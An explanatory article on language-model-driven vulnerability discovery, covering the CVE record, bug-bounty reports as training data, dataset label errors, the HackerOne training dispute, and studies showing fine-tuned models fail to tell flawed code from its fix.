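# Autonomous vulnerability discovery with language models: bug-bounty reports, the CVE record and the risk of mass exploitation

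## Software flaws, the records kept of them, and how language models came to find them

In autonomous vulnerability discovery, programs search software for security flaws without human help. The most capable now run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Defenders use these programs to find and repair flaws, but attackers can use the same programs to find and exploit them. In *SoK*, a survey of more than 50,000 sources and some 300,000 public flaw records, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) concluded that by October 2025 such systems could find, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human help. They also found that the number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026.

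Bug-bounty reports and the CVE record both predate language models. Outsiders send bug-bounty reports to software makers in return for a reward, while the CVE record is the public list of known flaws. Both are possible training material for models, and researchers also use the CVE record to look for the models' effects on the world.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its owner meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's data. Most bugs, such as a misplaced button, are not vulnerabilities because they give nobody access to anything they shouldn't have. A behaviour should count only if it has some security impact, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public list of vulnerabilities. Borderline cases require judgement. An insecure default setting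 normally counts, but flooding a server with traffic until it fails normally does not. A deliberately malicious program normally does not count either, because it contains no mistake.

An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. A proof of concept is an exploit that a researcher writes only to show that the flaw is real. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. After disclosure or a patch it becomes an n-day, which still threatens anyone who has not updated. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on users' machines. Long patch gaps are one reason for mass exploitation, in which attackers hit many organisations in a short time through the same flaw or through many flaws at once.

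### One flaw from beginning to end

A harmless example comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Many other applications use its library, libcurl. These applications keep a "handle" for each transfer, which holds settings and cookies (small pieces of text that websites use to recognise visitors), and they can copy a handle. In some circumstances the copy recorded the word "none" as the name of its cookie file. If the application's working folder contained a file of that name in the right format, libcurl would load cookies from it. Someone able to put such a file in the folder could therefore add cookies to the application.

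Daniel Stenberg (2023), in the advisory *curl*, traced the flaw to the code change that introduced the copying function in version 7.9.1. The faulty logic was older, but it did not cause this problem until that function was added. *CURL-CVE-2023-38546* (2023), an entry in OSV, an open database of flaws in open-source software, lists more than 150 affected releases from 7.9.1 onward.

On 14 September 2023 someone using the name w0x42 reported it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of vulnerabilities. The owner announces which software the programme covers and roughly what it pays, and finders send their reports in privately. The bounty company or the software's maintainer then triages each report, deciding whether it is valid, new and serious. The maintainer is the person or team responsible for the software,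 and is often an unpaid volunteer. Finders whose reports fail triage usually earn nothing, but even a bad report takes up the recipient's time, however little effort the sender put into it. The report from w0x42 passed triage, and OSV lists an award of $540.

The curl project rated the flaw as low severity. An attack required a series of conditions, and even a successful one was unlikely to do much harm. The fix was a small change that stopped libcurl from storing the file name in that place. On 3 October Stenberg notified a mailing list for Linux distributors, who package curl for their own users. On 11 October, 27 days after the report, the project released the fixed version, 8.4.0, and the advisory.

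In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits a set time, often 90 days, before publishing details, so that a fix exists by the time attackers can read about the flaw. A guide by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates such disclosures, lists the finder's steps as writing a report, giving it to someone, and optionally preparing a publication. No single authority sets the terms, and the CVE Program requires no particular disclosure policy. Lbath and colleagues explain that the waiting period assumes discovery is scarce, so a second person is unlikely to find the same flaw before the fix is ready. They cite one estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Cheap automated discovery puts that assumption in doubt.

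Installation, the last stage, has no single date. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-38546* (2023), the distributor added the fix separately to each older curl package that its releases still used. Apple instead adopted the whole of curl 8.4.0. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-42915* (2024), Apple's notice of the update, listing the macOS and iOS versions concerned, arrived on 22 January 2024. That was more than three months after curl's release, though some of those versions may have reached users sooner. Neither case is unusually slow. Lbath and colleagues cite research finding that a patch for software on office computers could take over six months to reach 90% of an organisation's machines, and another study finding that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

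### What a CVE record contains

The curl flaw is publicly identified as CVE-2023-38546. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a list that gives each disclosed flaw an identifier so that software makers, customers and researchers know they mean the same one. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsors the programme and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. The records come from organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities. Many are software makers that cover their own products, and others are open-source projects, research groups, national response teams or bounty companies. HackerOne issued the curl record and published it on 18 October 2023, a week after the advisory.

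A record is "reserved" when an issuer sets an identifier aside and "published" once the issuer fills it in. A record that turns out to be a mistake is marked "rejected" but stays on the list so that people can see it is invalid. A published record must have the identifier, the affected products and versions, a prose description and at least one public reference. Much else in the CVE Program's official format is optional. A reference is required because the record must not be the flaw's first and only disclosure. In practice, the substance is in the advisory, code change or bounty report that the record links to.

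Three further labels often travel with a record, and people sometimes read one as if it were another.

The severity score rates a flaw from 0 to 10 using a public formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The curl flaw scored 3.7, which is low. According to Ubuntu's breakdown of the score, an attacker could reach the flaw over a network, without an account or any action by the user, but the attack was complex and could do only limited damage to the integrity of data. This base score reflects how hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do, but not whether anyone has tried it.

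The weakness class comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard classification of kinds of flaw. The curl project filed its flaw under CWE-73, external control of a file name or path.

The third label is a listing in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which CISA set up under *BOD 22-01*, a directive that requires US federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw listed. CISA lists a flaw if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear action for affected organisations to take. Failed attacks count as exploitation, even those on a honeypot (a decoy machine set up to attract attackers), but scanning for the flaw or publishing a proof of concept does not. A listing is therefore good evidence that attackers have used a flaw. The absence of a listing is much weaker evidence that they have not, because an attack cannot lead to a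 listing if nobody noticed it or if the flaw never got an identifier.

Much of this extra detail used to come from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards institute NIST maintains on top of the CVE list. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff added scores and product lists to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear the backlog. Since 15 April 2026 they have given priority to flaws in the KEV catalogue, in software the federal government uses, and in software NIST defines as critical (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog*, 2026). NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the issuer has supplied one. The quality of a record outside the three priority groups may therefore depend entirely on its issuer.

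That can be a problem even for a well-documented flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-38546* (2023), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the curl record, lists the weakness class as "Unavailable / Other", although the curl project had published one. OSV's *CVE-2023-38546* (2023) reproduces the issuer's field for affected versions, which names 8.4.0, the version with the fix. A separate product list in the same entry has the right range. A person who follows the link to the advisory can quickly resolve the discrepancy, but a program that reads only the issuer's field will flag the fixed version as vulnerable and miss the versions that are.

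The number of CVE records also doesn't exactly match the number of flaws. Apple's notice about curl has its own identifier, CVE-2023-42915, for "multiple issues" that curl had already fixed. The CVE rules in force since August 2026 prohibit issuers from treating a component update as a new vulnerability in the product that contains the component.

For the study of AI, the most awkward gap in the records is how the finder worked. Stenberg's advisory credits w0x42 with the report and Stenberg with the patch, but does not indicate whether w0x42 read the code by eye, ran a testing tool or used a language model. INCIBE's copy names nobody. This is partly because the rules forbid issuers to credit people or tools in the description and make the separate credits field optional. Credits can also be lost when records are passed on. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, collects credits and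 shows them on its advisory pages, but Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, found that they do not reach the files that other programs read. In a follow-up message, Syed (2026) traced 43 credited records into the NVD, whose interface has no field for credits, and all 43 had lost them. Lbath and colleagues could find an AI system named as finder for only 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026. Because so many records omit how the flaw was found, the true share could be a good deal higher, but the records alone cannot show by how much.

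### Models, agents and the measures of their work

A language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of text, including computer code, to predict what comes next. This training is enough for it to write working code, explain code it was not trained on, and often find errors in that code. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, such as pairs of functions before and after a security fix. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download and run. Developers keep other models on their own computers and decide who may use them and for what.

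An agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task by using tools over many steps. In vulnerability discovery, these are mostly the tools a human researcher would use, such as file search, a way to run the program and a place to keep notes. The agent reads some code and identifies a possible flaw, for instance that a function fails to check a length that an outsider can choose. To test this, it may trace the value back to where it enters the program, or run the program on a test input and observe the result. This step rules out many possible flaws, because another part of the code already prevents the problem. If one survives, the agent writes a report, ideally with a proof of concept that lets the maintainer see the fault directly.

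Unlike most earlier automation, agents check their findings. Fuzzers feed a program masses of unusual inputs and watch for crashes, and static analysers search code for suspicious patterns without running it. Both produce long lists of possible flaws, many of them false alarms, so human experts had to sort the lists, prove which flaws were real and fix them.

Precision and recall measure how well any such method works. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of existing flaws that the method finds. If a program contains 20 flaws and an agent reports 10, of which 8 are real, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Low precision wastes maintainers' time, so they notice it immediately. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so researchers can measure recall only on test material whose flaws they already know. Lbath and colleagues grade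 systems on precision for this reason, so a system can get a high grade while missing most flaws.

"Autonomous" also needs a definition, because developers use the word loosely. Lbath and colleagues adapted the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At their level A3, the agent plans and runs the whole task, but a person still prepares each target or steps in when the agent gets stuck. At A4, it completes the task on a given target without human intervention, and at A5 it also chooses its own targets. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level, so an agent can count as fully autonomous at discovery even if its developer employs people to read every report before sending it.

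Efforts to automate the search for flaws predate language models. Fuzzing had long automated the search for crashes, and about ten years before the current systems, the US defence research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which competing machines had to find, prove and patch flaws by themselves. In early 2024 language models mostly did single steps in human-designed pipelines, such as writing the small test programs that a fuzzer needs. Later that year Google's agent Big Sleep reported zero-days in real software. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which finished in 2025, had teams build systems to find and patch flaws in open-source projects, including flaws planted by the organisers. By the middle of 2025 some agents were completing the search on a given target without human intervention. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose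 model that had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, nearly all of them without human steering. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave access to a group of large technology companies and some 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

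## What bug-bounty reports and CVE records contain as training data

Training a model to find flaws requires examples of flawed code, similar code without the flaws, and an explanation of the difference. Neither public archive supplies all three. Bug-bounty reports explain flaws in prose but seldom include the flawed code. CVE records contain little explanation, but many link to a fix, from which a researcher can recover the code before and after the change.

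### Disclosed bug-bounty reports

A report submitted through HackerOne becomes public only if the programme that received it agrees, and most stay private. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public reports to 316 programmes for *From Reviewers' Lens*. *HackerSignal* (2026), a collection of security texts from many sources, has 9,453, with an average length of 191 words. That is about 1.8 million words, which is very little text for a language model. The public reports are also a small part of what HackerOne holds. The CyberSec Guru's anonymous blog post *What Happened to HackerOne?* quotes figures of 46,947 submissions in March 2026 alone, about a quarter of them valid, which is more valid reports in one month than either collection contains.

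A disclosed report usually has a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, a weakness class, a severity rating and the comments exchanged between finder and reviewer. Unlike a CVE record, the comments can show why a reviewer accepted or rejected a claim. But the text is often incomplete, since some finders put their evidence in screenshots or videos. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how models judge severity, excluded reports whose technical content was behind dead links and reports under 100 words. It used reports from HackerOne and from Huntr, a bounty site for open-source software, and only Huntr's included the full breakdown of the severity score. Reports also usually lack a way to trace them to the code, since only 6.5% of those in *HackerSignal* contain a CVE identifier.

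The archive leans heavily towards websites. Variants of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser, make up 13.8% of the reports that Zheng and colleagues collected. None of the ten most frequent types is a memory error, a kind of flaw common in operating systems. Ten programmes account for 38% of the reports, and the US Department of Defense's has the most. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), a study of one kind of access-control flaw on HackerOne, warns that makers of developer tools are over-represented, while financial technology, health care and companies' internal systems are under-represented.

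Rejected reports could be especially useful for training, because they are examples of plausible claims that failed. But only 1,400 of the archive's 9,942 reports (14%) are invalid, compared with about three quarters of all reports submitted to HackerOne. A model trained on the archive would therefore greatly overestimate how often a reported flaw is real.

A report marked "invalid" may still describe a real flaw. One report correctly said that a website revealed a file path, but reviewers rejected it because the site was outside the programme's scope. Zheng and colleagues also found 259 pairs of nearly identical reports on which reviewers had reached different verdicts. The finder with the higher reputation score got the better verdict in 60% of the pairs, and the finder with the lower score did in 25%. In the rest, the scores were equal. The study suggests that reviewers may be more lenient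 towards people they trust, but experienced finders may also be better at choosing targets where a given flaw matters. In one pair, the finders reported the same weakness with much the same proof on two organisations' websites, and the reviewer who rejected one of the reports explained that nothing sensitive was at stake on that site. A model trained on these verdicts would learn some mixture of technical judgement, programme rules and reviewers' habits.

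### From CVE records to code

The CVE List is far larger, with more than 300,000 records from about a decade, but a model trained on the records alone would mostly learn how people describe flaws. The records also give little background on each flaw. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and Lbath and colleagues could work out the age of the faulty code for only 2 to 3% of records outside the Linux kernel.

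Researchers get from a record to code by following the record's references to the commit (a recorded change to a program) that fixed the flaw. They then extract the functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) that the commit changed. They use the old versions as examples of flawed code and the new versions, often with other nearby functions, as examples of sound code. This works only where the code and its history are public, which excludes most commercial software.

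Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, compared five widely used datasets of labelled functions. The shares below follow from their counts.

| Dataset | Functions | Flawed functions | Share flawed | Weakness classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDISC (2018) | 1,290,000 | 83,000 | 6% | 5 |
| Devign (2019) | 27,000 | 12,400 | 45% | none |
| LineVul (2022) | 189,000 | 10,900 | 6% | 91 |
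| PrimeVul (2024) | 235,800 | 7,000 | 3% | 140 |
| MegaVul (2024) | 339,000 | 17,400 | 5% | 169 |

LineVul, PrimeVul and MegaVul take their labels from fixes for CVE-listed flaws. The two older datasets are Devign, which specialists labelled by reading code changes, and VDISC, which static analysers labelled. A model trained on VDISC partly learns to imitate those analysers, including their mistakes, which reduces the value of the dataset's great size. All five datasets are much bigger than the bounty archive. PrimeVul's training text contains 225 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly a hundred times as many as all the disclosed HackerOne reports.

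### Why rare flaws produce many false alarms

For anyone who wants to use a detector, the share of flawed functions matters more than the size of the dataset. Suppose a detector gives the right answer for 90% of flawed functions and for 90% of sound ones, and somebody runs it on the whole of PrimeVul:

- Of the 7,000 flawed functions, it flags 90%, or 6,300.
- Of the 228,800 sound functions, it wrongly flags 10%, or 22,880.
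- It raises 29,180 alarms in total, and 6,300 of them, or about 22%, are right.

On PrimeVul, nearly four in five of the detector's alarms are false, and it still misses 700 flaws. On Devign, where almost half the functions are flawed, 88% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. High precision on Devign is therefore a poor guide to how a detector would perform where flaws are rare. Accuracy is no better, because a program that labelled every function in PrimeVul as sound would be right 97% of the time and find no flaws.

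The result depends on the exact share of flawed functions. Zibaeirad and Vieira put that share of PrimeVul at 4.6% in another passage, and at that rate about 30% of the alarms would be right. With a better detector, one that was right 99% of the time on both flawed and sound functions, about 75% of the alarms would be right even at the 3% share.

Nobody knows what share of functions in ordinary software are flawed. Functions in PrimeVul come largely from code where somebody had already found a flaw, so a whole program probably has a lower proportion of flawed functions, and a detector's precision there would be lower still. Undiscovered flaws have the opposite effect, because the dataset counts the functions that contain them as sound. Either way, a detector that only scores functions, without checking its findings as an agent does, would leave people with a long list of findings to sort.

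### How good the labels are

The calculation above assumes that the labels are right, and many are not. In 2023, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi pointed out wrong labels in vulnerability datasets. Zibaeirad and Vieira examined individual functions. They built a collection called CWE-Trace from 417 flaws in the Linux kernel, pairing flawed code with its fixed version. Two reviewers removed changes unrelated to security and cases missing too much of the surrounding code.

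CWE-Trace compared its labels with those in PrimeVul, MegaVul and LineVul for 281 overlapping samples. About 31% of the samples had the wrong weakness class in those datasets, ranging from 22% in LineVul to 33% in MegaVul. The wrong labels often named the symptom of a flaw instead of its cause. CWE-Trace's own reviewers judged which labels were wrong, and every sample comes from the kernel, so the error rate across the full datasets could be higher or lower.

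A commit that fixes a flaw often also changes functions that did not cause it, and automatically extracted datasets attach the same CVE identifier to all of them. Zibaeirad and Vieira counted 51 of these other functions, each labeled "safe", for every function that was the root cause. Many of those labels may be correct, but a model learns almost nothing about the flaw from them.

Extraction also separates functions from code that a reader needs to recognize the flaw. One flaw in CWE-Trace, CVE-2024-41010, arose because a kernel field could hold only "yes" or "no" when the program needed it to hold a count. The function that used the field looks correct unless the reader also sees the field's definition, which is in a different file. A dataset of single functions would label this function as flawed without including the evidence, which may be one reason the models that Zibaeirad and Vieira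 trained on such datasets did no better than chance.

Contamination, where a model does well on a test because its training data included the answers, is a reasonable worry for CWE-Trace, since about 60% of its older flaws appear in at least one of the three datasets. Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that 84% of the overlapping samples carry no usable memorisation signal, meaning that a model could not gain from having seen them, but their counts do not support that figure. They rule out 88 samples because the weakness class is wrong, and all 49 samples from LineVul because the training portion contained only safe functions for the eight LineVul flaws they checked. Even with no overlap between the two groups, that is 137 of 281 samples, or 49%. Their own table lists 11 of the LineVul samples as misclassified, so the total is about 126, or 45%. A model could also remember that a function was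 flawed even if its weakness class was wrong.

Two datasets can share a CVE identifier without sharing the flawed function. In MegaVul, the identifier often referred to a different function in another part of the kernel. Checking for contamination therefore requires comparing the code itself.

Removing data that overlaps with test material can eliminate most of a dataset. In *Cyber-JEV*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started with 148,462 candidate functions from several public datasets. They excluded everything related to their test material, including code from the same project, fixes from the same commit and near-copies. This left 197 flawed and 5,026 sound functions from the datasets that contain both kinds. Another 17 archives of security fixes added 3,357 flawed functions but no sound ones.

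Nearly all the flawed functions came from the fix archives and all the sound ones came from elsewhere, so if the sources had simply been combined, a model could have got most answers right by recognising a project's style, without learning anything about flaws. Zhao and colleagues therefore went back to the original commits and added two kinds of comparison: the repaired version of each flawed function, where they could recover it, and unchanged functions from the same file. The unchanged functions are presumed sound only because nobody had reported a flaw in them.

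### Flaws that never reach the data

All datasets built from fixes rest on the same presumption. A flaw enters them only if somebody looked for it, found it, reported it to someone who accepted it, and published it with a public fix. Other flaws are missing or, worse, included among the examples of sound code. Lbath and colleagues found that severe flaws at least ten years old were still being discovered in 2026. Any dataset that included the affected functions before then would have labeled them as sound.

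The gaps in bug-bounty reports and CVE records are probably not random. People search where bounties pay well or where the code is easy to obtain, and fuzzers mostly find crashes. A subtle error in the business rules of a hospital's internal system is unlikely to appear in either source. Training on these records may therefore steer a model towards the kinds of flaw that people and tools already find, and recall measured against the same records has the same bias.

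### The dispute over private reports

Private bounty reports would fill some of these gaps. They far outnumber the public ones, come from programmes that publish nothing, and include the rejected claims missing from the public archive. In early 2026, some bug-bounty researchers suspected that HackerOne was already using these reports to train AI.

HackerOne had launched Agentic PTaaS, a service in which AI agents and human experts carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). The launch text, published in Digital IT News' *HackerOne Introduces Agentic PTaaS for Enterprise Pentesting*, described the agents as "trained and refined using proprietary exploit intelligence" from years of testing companies' systems. Researchers asked whether that intelligence came from their submissions. This mattered to them because a report can contain an unfixed flaw, working exploit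 code and details of a customer's defences, and because they could be helping to build their own competitor.

HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, denied that the company trains generative models on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, either itself or through third parties, according to SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*. Sprague also said that the company's AI system, Hai, is not meant to replace researchers. Two rival platforms, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, said they do not allow the use of researchers' data to train models, and that researchers remain responsible for what their own AI tools produce.

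HackerOne later promised in *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026) not to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve language models on "confidential customer or researcher data". Its AI suppliers, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, must not keep the data or train on it. The same post lists researchers' submissions among the material that HackerOne's AI processes. This is compatible with the promise because training changes a model's parameters, whereas processing a report means giving it to an already trained model for a particular task, such as checking whether the report duplicates an earlier one.

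A company can still benefit from reports without training on them. According to HackerOne's documentation for Agentic PTaaS, findings from one test inform later tests of the same programme. This may be why the denial did not settle the matter. The CyberSec Guru points to a product page that advertised "12+ years of real-world vulnerability data", and to researcher terms in force since 11 May 2026 that give HackerOne rights over submitted data in order to operate and develop its services. According to the blog, HackerOne says its security intelligence consists of methods its experts developed from experience and industry standards, and does not reuse confidential reports. If so, "trained" in the launch text was loose marketing language. Outsiders cannot verify this explanation because they cannot inspect what went into the agents.

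Both the platform and the organisation that runs a programme hold the reports, and the organisation can put them to its own uses. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes how the software company built an agent to triage incoming reports and calibrated it against 3,300 real ones. Calibrating an agent need not involve training a model, but a platform's promise about its own models would not by itself prevent a customer from training one on the reports.

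Once a report is disclosed, anyone can collect it. The commitment from Singh and Prins covers confidential data, so it doesn't extend to published reports. Sprague's denial was broader, but it applied only to HackerOne and its suppliers. *Narratives Mislead* gathered its reports by crawling public pages, and developers of large language models, who collect text from across the web, have probably gathered many of the same reports.

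## What models learn when trained on vulnerability records

A model trained on vulnerability records could learn what makes code unsafe, such as copying data without checking its length, or it could learn only features that tend to accompany flaws. In the public datasets, for example, flawed functions are longer than average, and some projects have far more of them than others. A model that relies on such features can do well on a test that mixes flawed functions with unrelated sound ones, without recognising the flaws.

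A harder test pairs a flawed function with its fixed version. The two do the same job and may differ by only a line or two, so a model has to recognise the flaw itself to give different answers. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) names the PrimeVul dataset of 2024 as one of the first to test language models this way. Models that had scored well on earlier datasets did far worse on PrimeVul's cleaner data, and they consistently failed to tell flawed functions from their fixed versions. Researchers later studied whether fine-tuning could close the gap.

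### Flawed kernel code against its own fix

Zibaeirad and Vieira used CWE-Trace to answer that question. It is their collection of 417 Linux kernel flaws, each paired with its fix, which makes 834 samples. Where a flaw involves several functions, the sample includes them all. They split the collection at 2025, into 314 older flaws and 103 newer ones. The models' training data ended around the start of 2025 or earlier, so it is unlikely to include the newer flaws.

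The study tested eight models as their developers released them, and 15 variants made by fine-tuning three models (Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1) on each of five datasets: VDISC, Devign, LineVul, PrimeVul and MegaVul. Each model had to judge whether a sample was flawed, first without help and then with a hint naming the weakness class. Half the samples were flawed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A missing answer counted as wrong.

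CodeLlama, which had none of this extra training, scored highest at 52.1%. The best of the 15 fine-tuned variants scored 50.4%. With 23 models tested, the top one would probably score a little above 50% by chance. Conventional tools did no better. The static analyser Semgrep found 0.3% of the older flaws and none of the newer ones.

A score near 50% can come from random guessing or from giving the same answer every time. To distinguish the two, Zibaeirad and Vieira introduced the Directional Failure Index, which is accuracy on flawed code minus accuracy on fixed code, in percentage points. A model that flags 97% of both the flawed and the fixed samples is right about 97% of the flawed code and 3% of the fixed code, so its overall accuracy is 50% and its index is +94. A model that calls nearly everything safe has a large negative index. An index near zero means that the model is about equally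 accurate on flawed and fixed code, which is also true of random guessing, so the index is useful only alongside accuracy.

The table gives results for the older flaws, averaged over the questions with and without a hint. The index is the difference between the first two columns, but it can appear off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right on flawed code | Right on fixed code | Overall | Index |
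|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, untuned | 97% | 3% | 50% | +95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, untuned | 7% | 92% | 50% | −86 |
| Llama 3.1, untuned | 29% | 70% | 50% | −41 |
| Llama 3.1, trained on PrimeVul | 2% | 94% | 48% | −92 |
| Llama 3.1, trained on VDISC | 93% | 6% | 50% | +86 |

Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that each model has its own fixed bias, which fine-tuning does not remove. The untuned models give this some support, since seven of the eight leaned the same way on the newer flaws as on the older ones, although for six of the eight the index moved by about 9 to 16 points. The fine-tuned models fit the conclusion less well. Llama 3.1 leaned moderately towards "safe" before training, almost always classified code as "safe" after training on PrimeVul, and almost always classified it as "flawed" after training on VDISC. Training could therefore change the bias drastically, but it did not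 make the model any better at telling flawed code from fixed code. The comparison for DeepSeek-R1 is weaker evidence because the untuned version had 7 billion parameters and the fine-tuned ones had 32 billion.

The index can also hide a bias. Mistral flagged nearly 90% of the fixed samples without a hint, but called most samples safe when given one, including most of the flawed ones. These opposite errors largely cancel out in the average, which gives Mistral an index of +12.

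Some of the apparent gains from fine-tuning come from answering more often. Qwen3-4B scored only 12% before training because it gave a verdict on only about a third of the samples. Its fine-tuned variants answered most of the time and scored between 40% and 50%, which is still no better than guessing.

The models did not improve most on the weakness classes in their training data, so the training probably did not teach them about particular kinds of flaw. They also did no better on flaws whose CVE identifiers appeared in that data, which suggests that memorisation was not inflating the scores. Samples with several functions were about as hard as single functions, so extra code alone did not help.

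The study also asked models to name the weakness class. StarCoder2 put 61% of the newer flaws in the right broad family, the best result of any untuned model. But 60% of those flaws belong to one family, so always naming that family would have done nearly as well. The best untuned model named the exact class 14.7% of the time. Training on VDISC, which covers only five classes, raised exact-class accuracy within those classes by up to 33 percentage points, but that is only five more correct answers out of 15 samples. Accuracy on other classes did not improve.

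### The semantic trap

Fine-tuned models often look much better than this when the sound examples in a test are unrelated to the flawed ones. Huang and colleagues measured how much of that success depends on the choice of sound examples. They built two collections from flawed functions in PrimeVul and two similar datasets. One combined the flawed functions with their fixed versions, and the other combined the same functions with unrelated sound code. They then fine-tuned five open-weight models of roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters on each collection.

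Models trained to distinguish flawed functions from unrelated sound ones were 75–82% accurate on tests of the same kind. When the test instead paired flawed functions with their fixed versions, the same models flagged about 97% of the flawed functions and 94–95% of the fixed ones. Their accuracy was about 58%, barely better than labelling every function flawed, since the published rates imply that about 57% of the test functions were. Huang and colleagues call this failure the semantic trap, in which a model recognises the kind of code where a flaw occurred but not whether the flaw is still there.

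Even models trained on flawed functions together with their fixes were only 56–58% accurate on new pairs.

Huang and colleagues also trained the models to write out their reasoning, using explanations from a more advanced model that already had the right answers. This reduced false alarms. Llama 3.1, after training on unrelated sound code, flagged 65% of fixed functions instead of 94%. But it also flagged fewer of the flawed functions, 69% instead of 97%. The difference between the two rates, which measures how well the model tells the versions apart, rose only from about 3 points to 5. The results for the other four models were similar, with differences of 3 to 6 points. So training with explanations mostly made the models flag fewer functions, whether flawed or fixed. In the failed explanations, Huang and colleagues often found that the models had misread program logic and invented descriptions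 of what library functions do.

Written reasoning did make the models less sensitive to superficial changes in the code. Huang and colleagues altered the test code in ways that leave its behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a function or adding blank lines. F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell by 4 to 7 points for models without written reasoning, and mostly by about 1 point or less for models with it. The larger drop suggests that models without written reasoning relied partly on names and layout instead of recognising the flaws themselves.

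Incorrect labels may account for part of the failure. If a supposed fix had nothing to do with security, no model could identify which version was flawed. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that more than half the labels in each source dataset are correct, but nearly half could still be wrong. However, reviewers checked the CWE-Trace samples by hand, and models did no better on them, so errors in the test labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Errors in the training labels could still matter, because the variants in both studies were trained on automatically collected data.

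### A partial counterexample

Zhao and colleagues designed Cyber-JEV to avoid this problem. It ranks functions so that human reviewers can start with the riskiest. In training, the model learns to score a flawed function above its fixed version and above unchanged functions from the same file.

The main test has 7,270 functions, 322 of them flawed, from projects absent from the training data. A ranking is usually measured by how often a randomly chosen flawed function scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, and guessing would give 50%. The untuned model scored 64%, which was worse than ranking the functions by length (69%). Ordinary fine-tuning raised the figure to 80%, and Cyber-JEV raised it to 81%. Among functions of similar length, Cyber-JEV still scored 77%, so it had learned more than to rank long functions higher.

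This is evidence that records can teach a model something useful. Ordinary fine-tuning produced its large gain from a training set with only 197 flawed functions. But when Zhao and colleagues simply added the flawed functions from the archives of security fixes, the figure dropped to 60%.

The models did less well when comparing flawed functions with their fixed versions. The table shows how often each model scored the flawed version higher on three sets of real fixes.

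| Model | 271 pairs | 72 pairs | 309 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 39.5% | 22.2% | 34.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.8% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Cyber-JEV | 47.6% | 62.5% | 52.4% |
| Variant without the unchanged functions | 55.7% | 80.6% | 63.1% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model rated the fixed version as riskier about two-thirds of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest this happens because fixes often add safety checks, which a model may treat as signs of danger. Cyber-JEV corrected most of this bias, but on the two larger sets it was still close to guessing. The variant that left out the unchanged functions from the same file did better on all three sets, but Zhao and colleagues kept them in the main system to balance sensitivity to fixes against the ranking of whole projects.

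Cyber-JEV therefore looks like a partial counterexample. It is much better at finding risky areas of code than at recognising whether a particular flaw is present. Such a ranking can still save reviewers work. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 1% of sound functions, Cyber-JEV found 33 of the 322 flaws and raised 69 false alarms. The commercial model Jev 1.13 found 7 flaws with 58 false alarms. But reviewers would have had to read 4,031 functions, over half the total, to find 306 of the 322 flaws. Zhao and colleagues have not yet used the system to look for new flaws.

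### Learning from reports instead of code

Bug reports are easier to classify in one respect, because much of the evidence is in the text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* (Soltaniani, Razzaq and Ghafari, 2026) tested whether models could pick out the security problems among ordinary bug reports. It used reports from five software projects, with the older half from each project for training and the newer half for testing.

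Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received instructions but no extra training, averaged 74% recall and 22% precision. The best fine-tuned model, a small one called DistilBERT, averaged 36% recall and 75% precision. Gemini found more of the security reports, but DistilBERT raised fewer false alarms. These results don't hold for all instructed models or all fine-tuned ones. GPT-4.1, with the same instructions as Gemini, had only 23% recall and 26% precision.

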